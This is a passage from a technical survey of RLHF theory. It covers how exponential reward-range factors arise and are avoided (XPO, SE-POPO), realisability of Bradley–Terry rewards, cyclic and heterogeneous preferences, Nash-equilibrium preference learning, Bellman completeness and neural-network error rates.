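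Comparisons can show which response is better even when raters are unanimous. In an argument in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), raters compare every pair in a set of responses once. If the better response always wins, these verdicts reveal the complete order. A developer could rank 141 responses this way with 10,000 comparisons, without learning the size of any gap. The exponential factor arises when the proof depends on the size of a gap and the available pairs are lopsided.

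The size of the reward gap may also matter less than the theorems imply. A correct answer might be worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, yet the Bradley–Terry gap between them grows without limit as raters become more reliable. In that case the fitted reward measures agreement among raters as well as quality.

### The conjecture about online learning

A learner that collects new comparisons during training can influence which pairs the raters see. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, or XPO, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) add an exploration bonus to direct preference optimisation. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, though their analysis also allows another fixed policy in the second role. After $T$ rounds their bound on the regularised regret is, up to logarithmic factors,

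$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}}.$$

$\Pi$ is the set of available policies, $V_{\max}$ bounds the rewards implicit in them, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how hard their responses are to cover with a single distribution. Chen and colleagues report that Xie and colleagues conjectured that the exponential dependence might be unavoidable.

Chen and colleagues attribute the factor to the choice of opponent. As the current policy improves, it beats the reference policy almost every time, whether its responses are excellent or just decent, so further comparisons provide little information about how to improve it. The same problem arose in the earlier example with rewards 5 and 6, but here an online learner can replace the baseline.

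### How SE-POPO avoids the factor

Their algorithm is called Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization (SE-POPO). It works as follows.

1. Take the reference policy as the first opponent.
2. In each round, draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, and ask a rater which is better.
3. Refit the reward model by maximising the log-likelihood of the verdicts plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the estimated probability that the policy derived from that reward model would beat the opponent. This derived policy becomes the current policy.
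4. After $T$ rounds, take a uniform mixture of the policies produced so far and make it the new opponent. Repeat the process about $R_{\max}$ times and return the last mixture.

The bonus implements optimism. Among reward models that fit the verdicts about equally well, it favours one that predicts a higher win rate. If the prediction is right, the policy is good, and if it is wrong, the error will show up in the next verdicts. XPO's bonus has the same purpose but uses estimated reward instead of win rate.

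Because the bonus is a win probability, the natural measure of progress is *preference regret*, the average of $P^*(y^*\succ y')-P^*(y\succ y')$, where $y^*$ is the best response, $y$ is the learner's and $y'$ is an opponent's. Chen and colleagues bound it by a term of order $\sqrt{d\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/T}$ per round, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for the KL penalty, and neither term contains the exponential factor.

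The next lemma converts preference regret to reward regret. Take $R_{\max}\ge1$. If $r^*(y)-r^*(y')\le1$, so that the learner's response is at most 1 better than the opponent's, then

$$r^*(y^*)-r^*(y)\;\le\;20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P^*(y^*\succ y')-P^*(y\succ y')\big].$$

The proof is short. Under the condition, $y$ beats $y'$ at most 75% of the time.

- If $y^*$ beats $y'$ more than 80% of the time, the two win probabilities differ by at least 1/20. The loss of reward is never more than $R_{\max}$, so the inequality holds.
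- If $y$ beats $y'$ less than 45% of the time, the difference is again at least 1/20, because $y^*$ wins at least half its comparisons.
- Otherwise both reward gaps to $y'$ lie between −1/2 and 3/2, where the logistic slope is always above 1/20.

Suppose the best response has reward 10 and the opponent's response has reward 0. If the learner's response has reward 0.5, it loses 9.5 in reward and 0.38 in win probability compared with the best response, a ratio of 25. If it has reward 6, it loses 4 in reward but only 0.0024 in win probability, a ratio of about 1,650. The lemma's condition excludes the second case.

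The opponent therefore has to improve. When its reward is far below the best policy's, the best policy almost always beats it, so a learner with low preference regret must also beat it well over half the time. The learner's reward is then higher than the opponent's by a constant amount, and the learner becomes the next opponent. After about $R_{\max}$ repetitions, with high probability, no response has a reward more than 1 above that of the opponent's response, so the lemma applies to the last run.

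In total, the algorithm finds a policy with regret at most $\epsilon$ using on the order of

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons, again up to logarithmic factors. The seventh power is steep, but for $R_{\max}=5$ it is about 78,000. Squaring $R_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}$, which is how that factor enters the number of comparisons in XPO's bound, gives 12 billion. (The remaining terms differ, so this compares only the growth with the range.)

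The theorem makes the restrictive assumption that every candidate *win probability* is linear in $d$ known features, which is not what a linear reward gives under Bradley–Terry. For a small, finite set of prompts and responses, each pair can have its own feature, so the refutation of the conjecture is sound there. For richer classes, Chen and colleagues replace $d$ with a general complexity measure, but they do not show how it depends on the reward range. Bounding it simply by comparing the steepest and flattest slopes of the logistic function would reintroduce the exponential factor. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a large neural network avoids that factor.

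According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a later line of work avoids the $e^{R_{\max}}$ dependence by optimising preference regret.

### What the experiments test

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for three rounds, using a separate reward model in place of human raters. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus. The first two columns of results come from held-out prompts judged by the same reward model. The others come from public benchmarks with a different judge.

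| Method | Win rate | Average reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.37% | −2.33 | 36.10% | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.01% | −2.09 | 38.23% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33% | −2.03 | 40.12% | 8.39 |

SE-POPO scores highest in every evaluation, but it beats XPO by only 0.3 points on held-out prompts. Its larger gain on AlpacaEval is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues used AlpacaEval results to choose the bonus weights for both methods, and they consider benchmarks with a different judge weak evidence.

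These results are weak evidence for the theorem. The implementation drew both responses from the current policy instead of using a periodically updated opponent, simplified the bonus, and set its weight to zero in the third round. None of the experiments varied the reward range.

A separate test of the opponent is more relevant. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO with both responses from the latest policy, and then with one of them from the initial model. After two rounds the win rates over the initial model were almost equal, 86.95% and 86.83%, but the average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. After three rounds the win rates were 91.24% and 89.44%. Similar win rates with clearly different rewards are what one would expect when comparisons against a weak opponent saturate. (The published table gives the better third-round average reward, −0.02 against −2.63, to the runs with the initial model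 as opponent. That contradicts both the accompanying text and the main results, so the two entries have probably been swapped.)

### A different exponential under KL regularisation

Exponential factors also appear in work on greedy sampling, where the learner uses its current reward estimate without a bonus. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on total regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds but contains a factor of $e^{\eta}$. Since $\eta=1/\beta$, a large $\eta$ means a weak KL penalty. Wang and colleagues remove a measure of the function class's complexity from the bound, but theirs still contains $\eta e^{2\eta}$.

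This exponential comes instead from the density ratio between regularised policies. With rewards in $[0,1]$, the regularised policy changes the probability of a response by a factor of at most $e^{\eta}$, so the ratio between two such policies is at most $e^{2\eta}$. The proofs use these limits to bound the error under one policy by the error under another. Wang and colleagues get the same $\eta e^{2\eta}$ for least squares on numerical scores, which needs no logistic conversion. In their comparison setting, the conversion adds only a constant factor because they fix the range at 1. These theorems therefore don't show how the bound changes as $R_{\max}$ grows.

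Exploration also removes the exponential dependence on $\eta$. Wang and colleagues show that an optimistic method has regret of order $\eta d$ or $\sqrt{dT}$, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier inputs can still mispredict a new one. In a small simulation with three prompts, three responses and numerical scores, greedy sampling had much lower regret for small and moderate $\eta$, but the optimistic method eventually did better as $\eta$ rose towards 2,000.

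### Fixed datasets

SE-POPO depends on replacing the opponent, which is impossible when the comparisons already exist. For fixed datasets, the guarantee by Huang, Zhan and colleagues keeps its $e^{2R_{\max}}$. Wu and colleagues prove that greedy optimisation reaches regularised regret $\epsilon$ with

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{6\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,C\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

comparisons, where $C$ is a worst-case density ratio for pairs of responses. The dependence on $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$ is a real improvement, but they again fix the reward range at 1.

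A small example shows that no method can avoid the exponential dependence on the reward range for every fixed dataset. Responses A and B have rewards 10 and 9, in an unknown order, and the baseline has reward 0. The data contain 5,000 comparisons of A with the baseline and 5,000 of B with the baseline. The expected number of baseline wins is 0.84, so there is a 43% chance that A and B win every time. The data are then the same for A and B, and any method can only guess which is better, even though rewards are bounded, realisability holds, and both good responses occur thousands of times.

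Direct comparisons of A with B would solve the problem quickly. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the reference policy, some direct comparisons will occur, but perhaps very few. When A and B each have probability 1%, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons contains about two. The data must cover pairs of similar quality as well as individual responses.

*On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) gives a problem-dependent bound on regret that falls exponentially with more data, as well as a worst-case regret of order $n^{-1/2}$. It measures a problem's difficulty by dividing a variance term for the estimated relative reward by the square of the true reward gap. Lopsided comparisons would inflate that variance, by the standard-error calculation above.

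### Replacing the logistic loss

One alternative keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but fits it by squared error, minimising $(\sigma(\hat\Delta)-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Both the labels and the predictions lie in $[0,1]$, so the earlier bound for least squares applies with a range of 1. It limits the mean squared error in win probability to $\tfrac{16}{3}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/n$, compared with $4\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/n$ for maximum likelihood. Recovering rewards still requires dividing by the same slope, so the exponential dependence on the reward range remains. Training may also become harder, because the gradient of the squared loss contains an extra factor $\sigma'(\hat\Delta)$, which is close to zero when the model gives the observed outcome a probability near 0.

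A more radical change is to fit the reward gap directly to $o-\tfrac12$. The exponential disappears because there is no logistic function to invert. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Wu and colleagues mention as a way to model preferences without a reward, applies this kind of squared loss to a policy's log-probability ratios. The fitted score is then no longer the Bradley–Terry reward. If both responses are drawn independently from one policy and the function class is rich enough, a response's score is its average win probability against that policy, up to an additive constant. Under Bradley–Terry, this score ranks responses correctly but compresses large reward gaps.

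With other pairings, the linear fit can even get the ranking wrong. Let A, B, C and D have rewards 10, 6, 5 and 0, and let raters compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. Given unlimited data, the linear fit places A 0.50 above D. It also places C 0.49 above D and B 0.23 above C, which puts B 0.72 above D, ahead of A. The logistic fit would rank all four correctly in the limit, but raters would prefer D to A in only about one in 22,000 comparisons of the two.

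The general preference model drops the reward and makes win probability the objective. Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both prove bounds for this model. These bounds need no conversion to reward, but they contain exponentials in $\eta$, again because of density ratios. Under this objective, the responses with rewards 5 and 6 are almost equally good against a weak opponent, since their win rates differ by less than half a percentage point. That is a problem if the reward gap between them reflects a difference that users care about.

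## Realisability: a true reward exists and the model can represent it

The guarantees quoted so far assume that a true reward function $r^*$ generates the labels (existence) and that the chosen class of networks contains it (membership). A larger network can fix a failure of membership but not of existence.

With numerical scores, the existence of a true reward $r^*$ requires almost no further assumption, because $r^*$ is the average score and bounded scores always have an average. Comparisons require a stronger assumption. For example, ten responses to a prompt form 45 pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model has to reproduce all 45 win probabilities from only nine independent reward differences.

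### How close the class comes to the true reward

Theorems assume membership in different strengths.

| Grade | What the theorem assumes |
|---|---|
| Exact membership | $r^*\in\mathcal R$ |
| Closeness at every input | Some $r\in\mathcal R$ has $\lvert r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\rvert\le\varepsilon_\infty$ for all $x$ and $y$ |
| Closeness on average | Some $r\in\mathcal R$ has $\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[(r-r^*)^2]\le a^2$ |
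| None (agnostic learning) | Nothing about $r^*$; the learner competes only with the best function in $\mathcal R$ |

In the earlier example with three responses, one reward model had all its error on C, which has probability 1%. If no function in the class does better, the class has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 but a worst-case error of 1.

The least-squares proof used exact membership when it said that the fitted model fits the data at least as well as $r^*$ does. If $r^*$ is outside the class, that can be false. The repair is to compare $\hat r$ with the best function in the class, whose mean squared error is $a^2$. Applying Bernstein's inequality to both functions gives, for rewards and scores in $[0,R_{\max}]$,

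$$\varepsilon^2\;\le\;3a^2+\frac{32}{3}\cdot\frac{R_{\max}^2\log(2|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}.$$

More data shrinks only the stochastic term. The factor of 3 comes from the proof, since least squares would reach $a^2$ itself with unlimited data. Closeness on average is therefore enough to control the fit on the training distribution, but moving to another policy can amplify $a^2$.

An agnostic guarantee is even weaker when the model is used to choose responses. Suppose that, for the three-response prompt, the class contains only the model that is wrong about C and a function that is off by 0.12 on every response. The second function gives 0.68, 0.62 and 0.12, so it ranks the responses correctly. The mean squared errors are 0.01 and 0.0144 respectively, so with enough data least squares returns the model that is wrong about C. The agnostic guarantee holds because no function in the class has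 a lower error, but choosing responses with this model gives a regret of 0.8, while the other function would have given none.

### Universal approximation

The universal approximation theorem states that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, some network with one hidden layer stays within $\varepsilon$ of the function everywhere on that set, as long as its activation function is not a polynomial. This does not by itself show that the true reward belongs to the model class.

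The theorem lets the network depend on the function and the tolerance, whereas a regression guarantee needs a class that the developer fixes in advance. A network with one input and $k$ hidden ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$, computes a function made of at most $k+1$ straight pieces. With $m$ pieces, the best approximation to $z^2$ on $[0,1]$ has a largest error of $1/(8m^2)$. This error is 0.00125 for ten pieces and never reaches zero, so no fixed class of this kind contains even $z^2$.

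Text is discrete, so a big enough network could in principle represent the true reward exactly on texts of limited length by storing a separate value for each text. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, and the logarithm of the class size would grow with the number of stored values, which makes the bound useless. Universal approximation therefore supports assuming that the model can get close to the true reward at every input if the class is allowed to grow, and the necessary rate of growth depends on how smooth the reward is.

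### Membership without identifiability

A true reward can belong to the class and still be impossible to find from the labels. A reward is identifiable if no other function in the class would produce the same distribution of labels. The free constant for each prompt can change without affecting that distribution, so it is not identifiable, but this is harmless.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes a more damaging one. The log odds of a win, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the reward gap under Bradley–Terry. Xing instead models them as

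$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta^*,$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the reward gap that a rater would see after full deliberation, $\beta\ge0$ measures attention (it is not the KL penalty here), and $\eta$ is a default, such as a bias towards the answer shown first. A win rate of 73% means log odds of 1. That could come from a gap of 1 with $\beta=1$, a gap of 10 with $\beta=0.1$, or two equally good responses with a default of 1. In fact, suitable defaults can make *any* assignment of rewards fit the observed win rates. A bigger network or more verdicts of the same kind can't separate these explanations.

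A win rate near 50% is ambiguous in the same way. The responses may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that raters seldom notice. Low attention increases the number of labels needed even when $\beta$ is known. Xing's lower bound for telling a gap of 1 from a gap of −1 with at most a 5% chance of error is 4 labels at $\beta=1$ and 325 at $\beta=0.1$.

Some rater biases do not worsen the model's fit. Suppose raters favour a confident tone, and their bias on each pair equals the difference between the two responses' tone scores. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, but the reward it recovers is quality plus tone. If one response is better by 1 in quality but worse by 2 in tone, the fitted reward ranks it second. Existence and membership both hold, but for this combined reward rather than the intended one, which is quality alone.

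### Realisability of the policy

For direct preference optimisation (DPO), the realisability assumption is that the language model can represent the policy that is optimal under the true reward and the KL penalty. Equivalently, the implicit rewards $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must include the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

Representing the reward can be much easier than representing the policy. For example, a prompt might ask for the two prime factors of a large number, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A reward model only has to multiply the two proposed factors and compare the result with the original number. If the reference policy guesses correctly once in a million attempts and $\beta=0.05$, the formula for the regularised policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the optimal policy is right 99.8%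 of the time. Representing that policy requires a network that can factor large numbers. This requirement depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy would be right less than three times in a million, which a network can match without being able to factor. When the policy class lacks the optimal policy, DPO incurs its own losses, which depend on the data.

### Three responses in a cycle

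The clearest case where no true reward exists is when preferences are cyclic. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. This can happen when a different attribute decides each comparison, for example accuracy in one and brevity in another. A reward that matched these preferences would need $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible.

Training still returns a reward when no true reward exists. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry fit minimises the average KL divergence from the true win probabilities to the fitted ones, with each pair weighted by how often raters compare it. The table gives the result for the cycle with unlimited data.

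| Share of comparisons: A–B, B–C, C–A | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | −0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |

With equal shares, the fit predicts 50% for every pair, so the cycle disappears. With unequal shares, the top response depends on which pair raters saw most, even though their preferences are the same in every row. In the second row, the fit predicts that A beats C 63% of the time, but C actually beats A 80% of the time.

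A Bradley–Terry reward can fail to exist even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. According to Xing, one exists if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. For example, suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%. Every majority agrees with the order A, B, C. But the log odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so a Bradley–Terry reward would require log odds of 2.4 for A over C, and the observed value is only 0.4. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The fit ranks B first even though a majority prefers A in both of its comparisons. Xing attributes such data to uneven attention, where raters readily notice the flaw in C when they compare it with B but can easily miss it when they compare it with A.

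Pukdee and colleagues checked the convergence on synthetic data. They trained a small network on preferences that follow Bradley–Terry and on altered preferences that do not, designed to have the same best-fitting reward. After 131,072 comparisons, the network's root-mean-square error relative to that reward was 0.10 with the Bradley–Terry preferences and 0.07 with the altered ones. Its average error in win probability was 0.028 and 0.066 respectively. When preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry, a network can therefore come close to the best-fitting reward and still predict win probabilities incorrectly.

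A developer can guarantee that a true reward exists by choosing how the preference pairs are generated. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the winner and loser of each pair come independently from two generators, one "good" and one "bad", a Bradley–Terry reward always exists. It equals $\log(p_+/p_-)$, the log ratio of the response's probabilities under the two generators. This reward reflects any difference between the generators, not just quality, so if the "good" one also writes longer answers, the reward will favour length. They warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be misspecified when the winner is an edited version of the loser, because the two are then not independent.

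### Raters with opposite tastes

Even if each rater has a consistent reward, the population may have none. Suppose 60% of raters give A, B and C the rewards 5, 0 and −5, and the other 40% give them −5, 0 and 5. Pooled over raters, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C each about 60% of the time. No single reward fits all three figures, because under the Bradley–Terry model the first two imply that A beats C about 69% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C rewards of 0.27, 0 and −0.27.

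The fitted rewards rank the responses as the majority does, but the gaps between them are about a twentieth as large. A policy that always picks the top-ranked response, A, gives 40% of people the response they like least. In this example, A still has the highest average reward, at 1, compared with 0 for B and −1 for C.

That agreement fails when the groups differ in how much they care. Suppose 70% of raters value A over B by 1, and 30% value B over A by 10. B is better by 2.3 on average, but A wins 51.2% of comparisons because each comparison counts once, however strongly the rater prefers one response. The fit therefore puts A ahead by 0.05. With only two responses there is no loop to check, and the Bradley–Terry model matches the data exactly.

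Pairwise verdicts may not even reveal that there are groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that such data cannot identify the mix of rater types, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. If raters are split evenly between the two opposed groups, every pair comes out at 50%, just as it would if all raters were indifferent. But if asked to rank all three responses, the opposed groups would nearly always answer A, B, C or C, B, A, while indifferent raters would give all six orders equally often.

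### How far real votes depart from a single reward

Xing applied the loop criterion to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Removing ties and model pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic part, which no reward can represent, made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce 4.2% or more with probability 0.008.

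So no single reward fits these votes exactly, but one comes close. After a correction for noise, the best Bradley–Terry fit loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison, against 0.28 bits for the 80% cycle above. The loss could be larger within a single prompt, because the items compared are whole language models and averaging over many prompts can hide cycles. Averaging over prompts or pooling voters can also create cycles, so the result doesn't show that uneven attention is the cause. The estimated excess loss was largest for coding prompts.

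Other evidence is harder to interpret. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, point out that Bradley–Terry reward models predict only about 70% of human verdicts correctly. But if raters are noisy, even the true reward would score well below 100%. They also used the same data to train a reward model, which scores each response alone, and a preference model, which reads both responses together. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, accuracy on reasoning comparisons was 87.8% for the reward model and 94.8% for the preference model, while the differences in other categories were less than two points. The gap in reasoning could reflect preferences that no reward can express, or simply that errors are easier to spot when the model sees both answers.

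### Win probabilities without a reward

The general preference model makes the weaker assumption that there is a preference function $P^*(y\succ y'\mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. It requires only that $P^*(y\succ y')$ and $P^*(y'\succ y)$ sum to one. Preferences can form cycles, so there may be no best response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore treats the problem as a game between two policies, where each policy's payoff is the probability that its response is preferred. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has an equilibrium policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy.

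For the 80% cycle, the equilibrium policy plays A, B and C with probability one third each. Against a rival that always answers A, this policy wins $\tfrac13(0.5+0.2+0.8)=50\%$ of the time. In a lopsided cycle where A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 80% and C beats A 60%, the equilibrium policy plays A with probability 3/8, B with 1/8 and C with 1/2. The Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons gives A, B and C rewards of 0.69, 0.14 and 0, so it ranks C last even though the equilibrium policy plays C most often.

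Finding the equilibrium in a large policy class requires an iterative method, and *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes two. In self-play, the uniform mixture of the policies from all iterations approximates the equilibrium. Nash-MD makes each update from a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, and its final policy approximates the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty.

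Membership is still necessary, now for preference functions. Ye and colleagues assume that $P^*$ belongs to a finite class $\mathcal P$. Their method for fixed datasets keeps every function in $\mathcal P$ that predicts nearly the same win probabilities on the data as the best-fitting one, and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's value against its toughest opponent is below the equilibrium value by at most

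$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

When the KL penalty is negligible, a shortfall of $\epsilon$ means that the policy wins at least $0.5-\epsilon$ of comparisons against any rival. For a million candidate functions, $\delta=0.05$ and $C=2$, the bound on the shortfall is 0.33 with 10,000 comparisons, which guarantees a win rate of 17%, and 0.033 with a million comparisons, which guarantees 47%.

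As before, a bound on win probabilities avoids the exponential dependence on the reward range. But the coverage coefficient $C$ is more demanding here because the data must cover the equilibrium policy paired with *every* possible opponent. Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can do this for language models.

The guarantee also concerns whether an answer wins comparisons rather than how good it is. In the example where 30% of raters strongly dislike A, the equilibrium is to answer A every time, since A wins 51.2% of comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls imposed transitivity the decisive disadvantage of models like Bradley–Terry. When the cyclic part of the preferences is small, as in the Arena votes, giving up the reward seems a large sacrifice to avoid this disadvantage. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model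 via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) instead keeps a reward and adds a separate cyclic term to the log odds.

### Problems with several steps

So far a whole response has counted as one action, so the problem has a single step and the reward class only has to contain $r^*$. An agent that edits code, runs the tests and edits again faces a multi-step problem, in which each action brings a reward and leads to a new state. The natural function to learn is then the optimal value function $Q^*(s,a)$, the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, where a discount factor $\gamma<1$ shrinks later rewards.

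Ordinary regression cannot fit $Q^*$ directly, because the data contain no direct labels for it. Fitted-Q methods use the current estimate $f$ to build labels, each equal to the observed reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state. They regress on those labels and repeat. The true function for each regression is $\mathcal Tf$, where the Bellman operator $\mathcal T$ takes the expected value of the label given the state and action. This function changes with $f$, so the model class $\mathcal F$ needs to contain the true function for every regression. This condition, $\mathcal Tf\in\mathcal F$ for every $f\in\mathcal F$, is called Bellman completeness.

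Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that, without completeness, the method can diverge even with infinite data, exact optimisation and a one-parameter class that contains the true value function. In a two-state example, both states lead to state 2, all rewards are zero, and the candidate functions give the states values $\theta$ and $2\theta$. The true values are zero, so $\theta=0$ represents them exactly. Each round sets both labels to $2\gamma\theta$, and least squares with equal weights changes the parameter to $\tfrac{6}{5}\gamma\theta$. With $\gamma=0.99$ the parameter grows by 18.8% per round, so a starting value of 1 reaches about 5,500 after 50 rounds. Completeness fails because no function in the class gives both states the same nonzero value.

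A larger class does not always help. In this example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, but adding the functions for the other values of $\theta$ destroys completeness. Jiang and Xie stress that this differs from ordinary regression, where a richer class can only come closer to the truth.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that no algorithm can, in general, manage with membership alone. They construct problems with two actions and a class of two functions that contains the value function of every policy, not only the optimal one. The largest density ratio between any policy's state–action distribution and the data is at most 16. Yet with $S$ states, any algorithm that uses fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ samples does badly on some problem in the family. In a single-step problem, a class of two functions would contribute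 only $\log 2$ to the bound.

The construction puts states in the data that no policy can reach. These create misleading correlations with the reachable states that take many samples to disentangle. Even when the data must come from actual policies, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed is at least polynomial in the number of states $S$ or exponential in the density ratio or the effective length of the problem. Under completeness and the same kind of coverage, however, known methods need a number of samples that does not depend on $S$.

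That positive result requires data that cover every policy. Often the data cover only the optimal one, which is called partial coverage. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that a class containing $Q^*$ can then fail even if it is also complete. Their example has four candidate functions and works roughly as follows:

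1. The first action is $u$ or $v$. One pays 1 with probability $\tfrac12$ and leads, through one of many intermediate states, to state A. The other pays 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta$ and leads in the same way to state B.
2. In state B, action $z$ pays 1. In state A, $z$ pays nothing, and of the other two actions one pays 1 and the other −2.
3. The data show only $z$ in both final states.

States A and B both have an optimal value of 1, so $Q^*$ is the same at every intermediate state and the learner cannot use it to tell which ones lead to B. But the learner can collect that value safely only in B. To find the way there, it must either detect the small difference $\Delta$ in the first reward, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples, or see the same intermediate state in two different parts of the data, which takes about $\sqrt S$ samples. With $\Delta=0.01$ and very many states, it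 needs on the order of 10,000 samples. Until then, guessing the first action and then playing $z$ loses about 0.5 out of a possible 1.51.

Learning becomes possible again under extra conditions, such as a clear gap in value between the best and second-best actions in every state, or a penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as the KL penalty. With that penalty and completeness, Liu and colleagues bound the loss in the penalised objective by a multiple of $\sqrt{C/n}$, where the multiple grows as the penalty weakens.

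If the reward is also unknown, the demands combine. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learners that see one score for a whole sequence of $H$ steps. They assume that the reward class contains the true per-step reward, and that the value class is approximately complete for *every* candidate reward, since the algorithm has to evaluate policies under rewards that may turn out to be wrong. If the mean squared error in completeness is at most $\varepsilon$, the regret bound is of order

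$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}+\sqrt{H\,C\,\varepsilon},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, optimisation error and the error in representing the value functions. Comparisons between whole sequences give the same leading term, up to constants from the preference model. These results need the total reward to be a sum over steps. If a sequence counts as a success only when every step succeeds, Ren and Xie prove that any method may need on the order of $2^H$ sequences, or about a billion for 30 steps.

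## Smooth rewards in place of exact realisability: error rates for neural networks

No fixed network class contains every plausible reward, so some theorems let the class grow with the dataset. They assume a limit on how abruptly the true reward can change, rather than assuming that the class contains it exactly. These theorems give an error rate, which is how fast the error falls as the data and the network grow together.

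### Smoothness and the size of the network

Let $z$ be a vector in $[0,1]^d$ that represents the prompt and response by $d$ numbers, and let $k$ be the largest integer strictly below $\beta$. A function is Hölder smooth with index $\beta$ if its partial derivatives up to order $k$ exist and are bounded, and every derivative $g$ of order $k$ satisfies

$$|g(z)-g(z')|\;\le\;K\,\|z-z'\|^{\beta-k}.$$

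Every $\beta$ below is this index, not the weight of the KL penalty. With $\beta=1$, the function can't change by more than $K$ per unit of distance. With $\beta=2$, its slopes can't change by more than $K$ per unit of distance.

Whether a reward is smooth depends on the representation as well as the reward. For example, one wrong digit can make a calculation worthless. If the vectors for the right and wrong versions are 0.01 apart and the reward drops from 1 to 0, then with $\beta=1$ the constant $K$ must be at least 100.

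A network with $s$ nonzero weights can approximate any such function to within about $s^{-\beta/d}$ everywhere, so its squared approximation error is about $s^{-2\beta/d}$. Its stochastic error is about $s/n$, because each weight has to be estimated from the same $n$ samples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total is

$$s^{-2\beta/d}+\frac{s}{n}.$$

A larger network reduces the first term and increases the second. They are equal at $s=n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$, where the squared error is of order

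$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

For $d=10$, $\beta=2$ and 10,000 samples, that means about 720 nonzero weights and a squared error of 0.072, up to a constant. With a million samples, the network should have 27 times as many weights, and the error is 3.7 times smaller.

This is the classical rate for smooth functions, which *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) credits to Stone's 1982 work. Networks fitted by least squares achieve it, and no method can improve the exponent for all functions of the given smoothness. The table shows the factor by which the sample must grow to halve the squared error.

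| Dimension $d$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 64 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 100 | $2\times10^{15}$ | 67 million | 64 |

The growth down each column is called the curse of dimensionality. Language models commonly represent a text with thousands of numbers, so smoothness alone gives a useless guarantee unless the reward is extremely smooth.

### Rewards built from simpler parts

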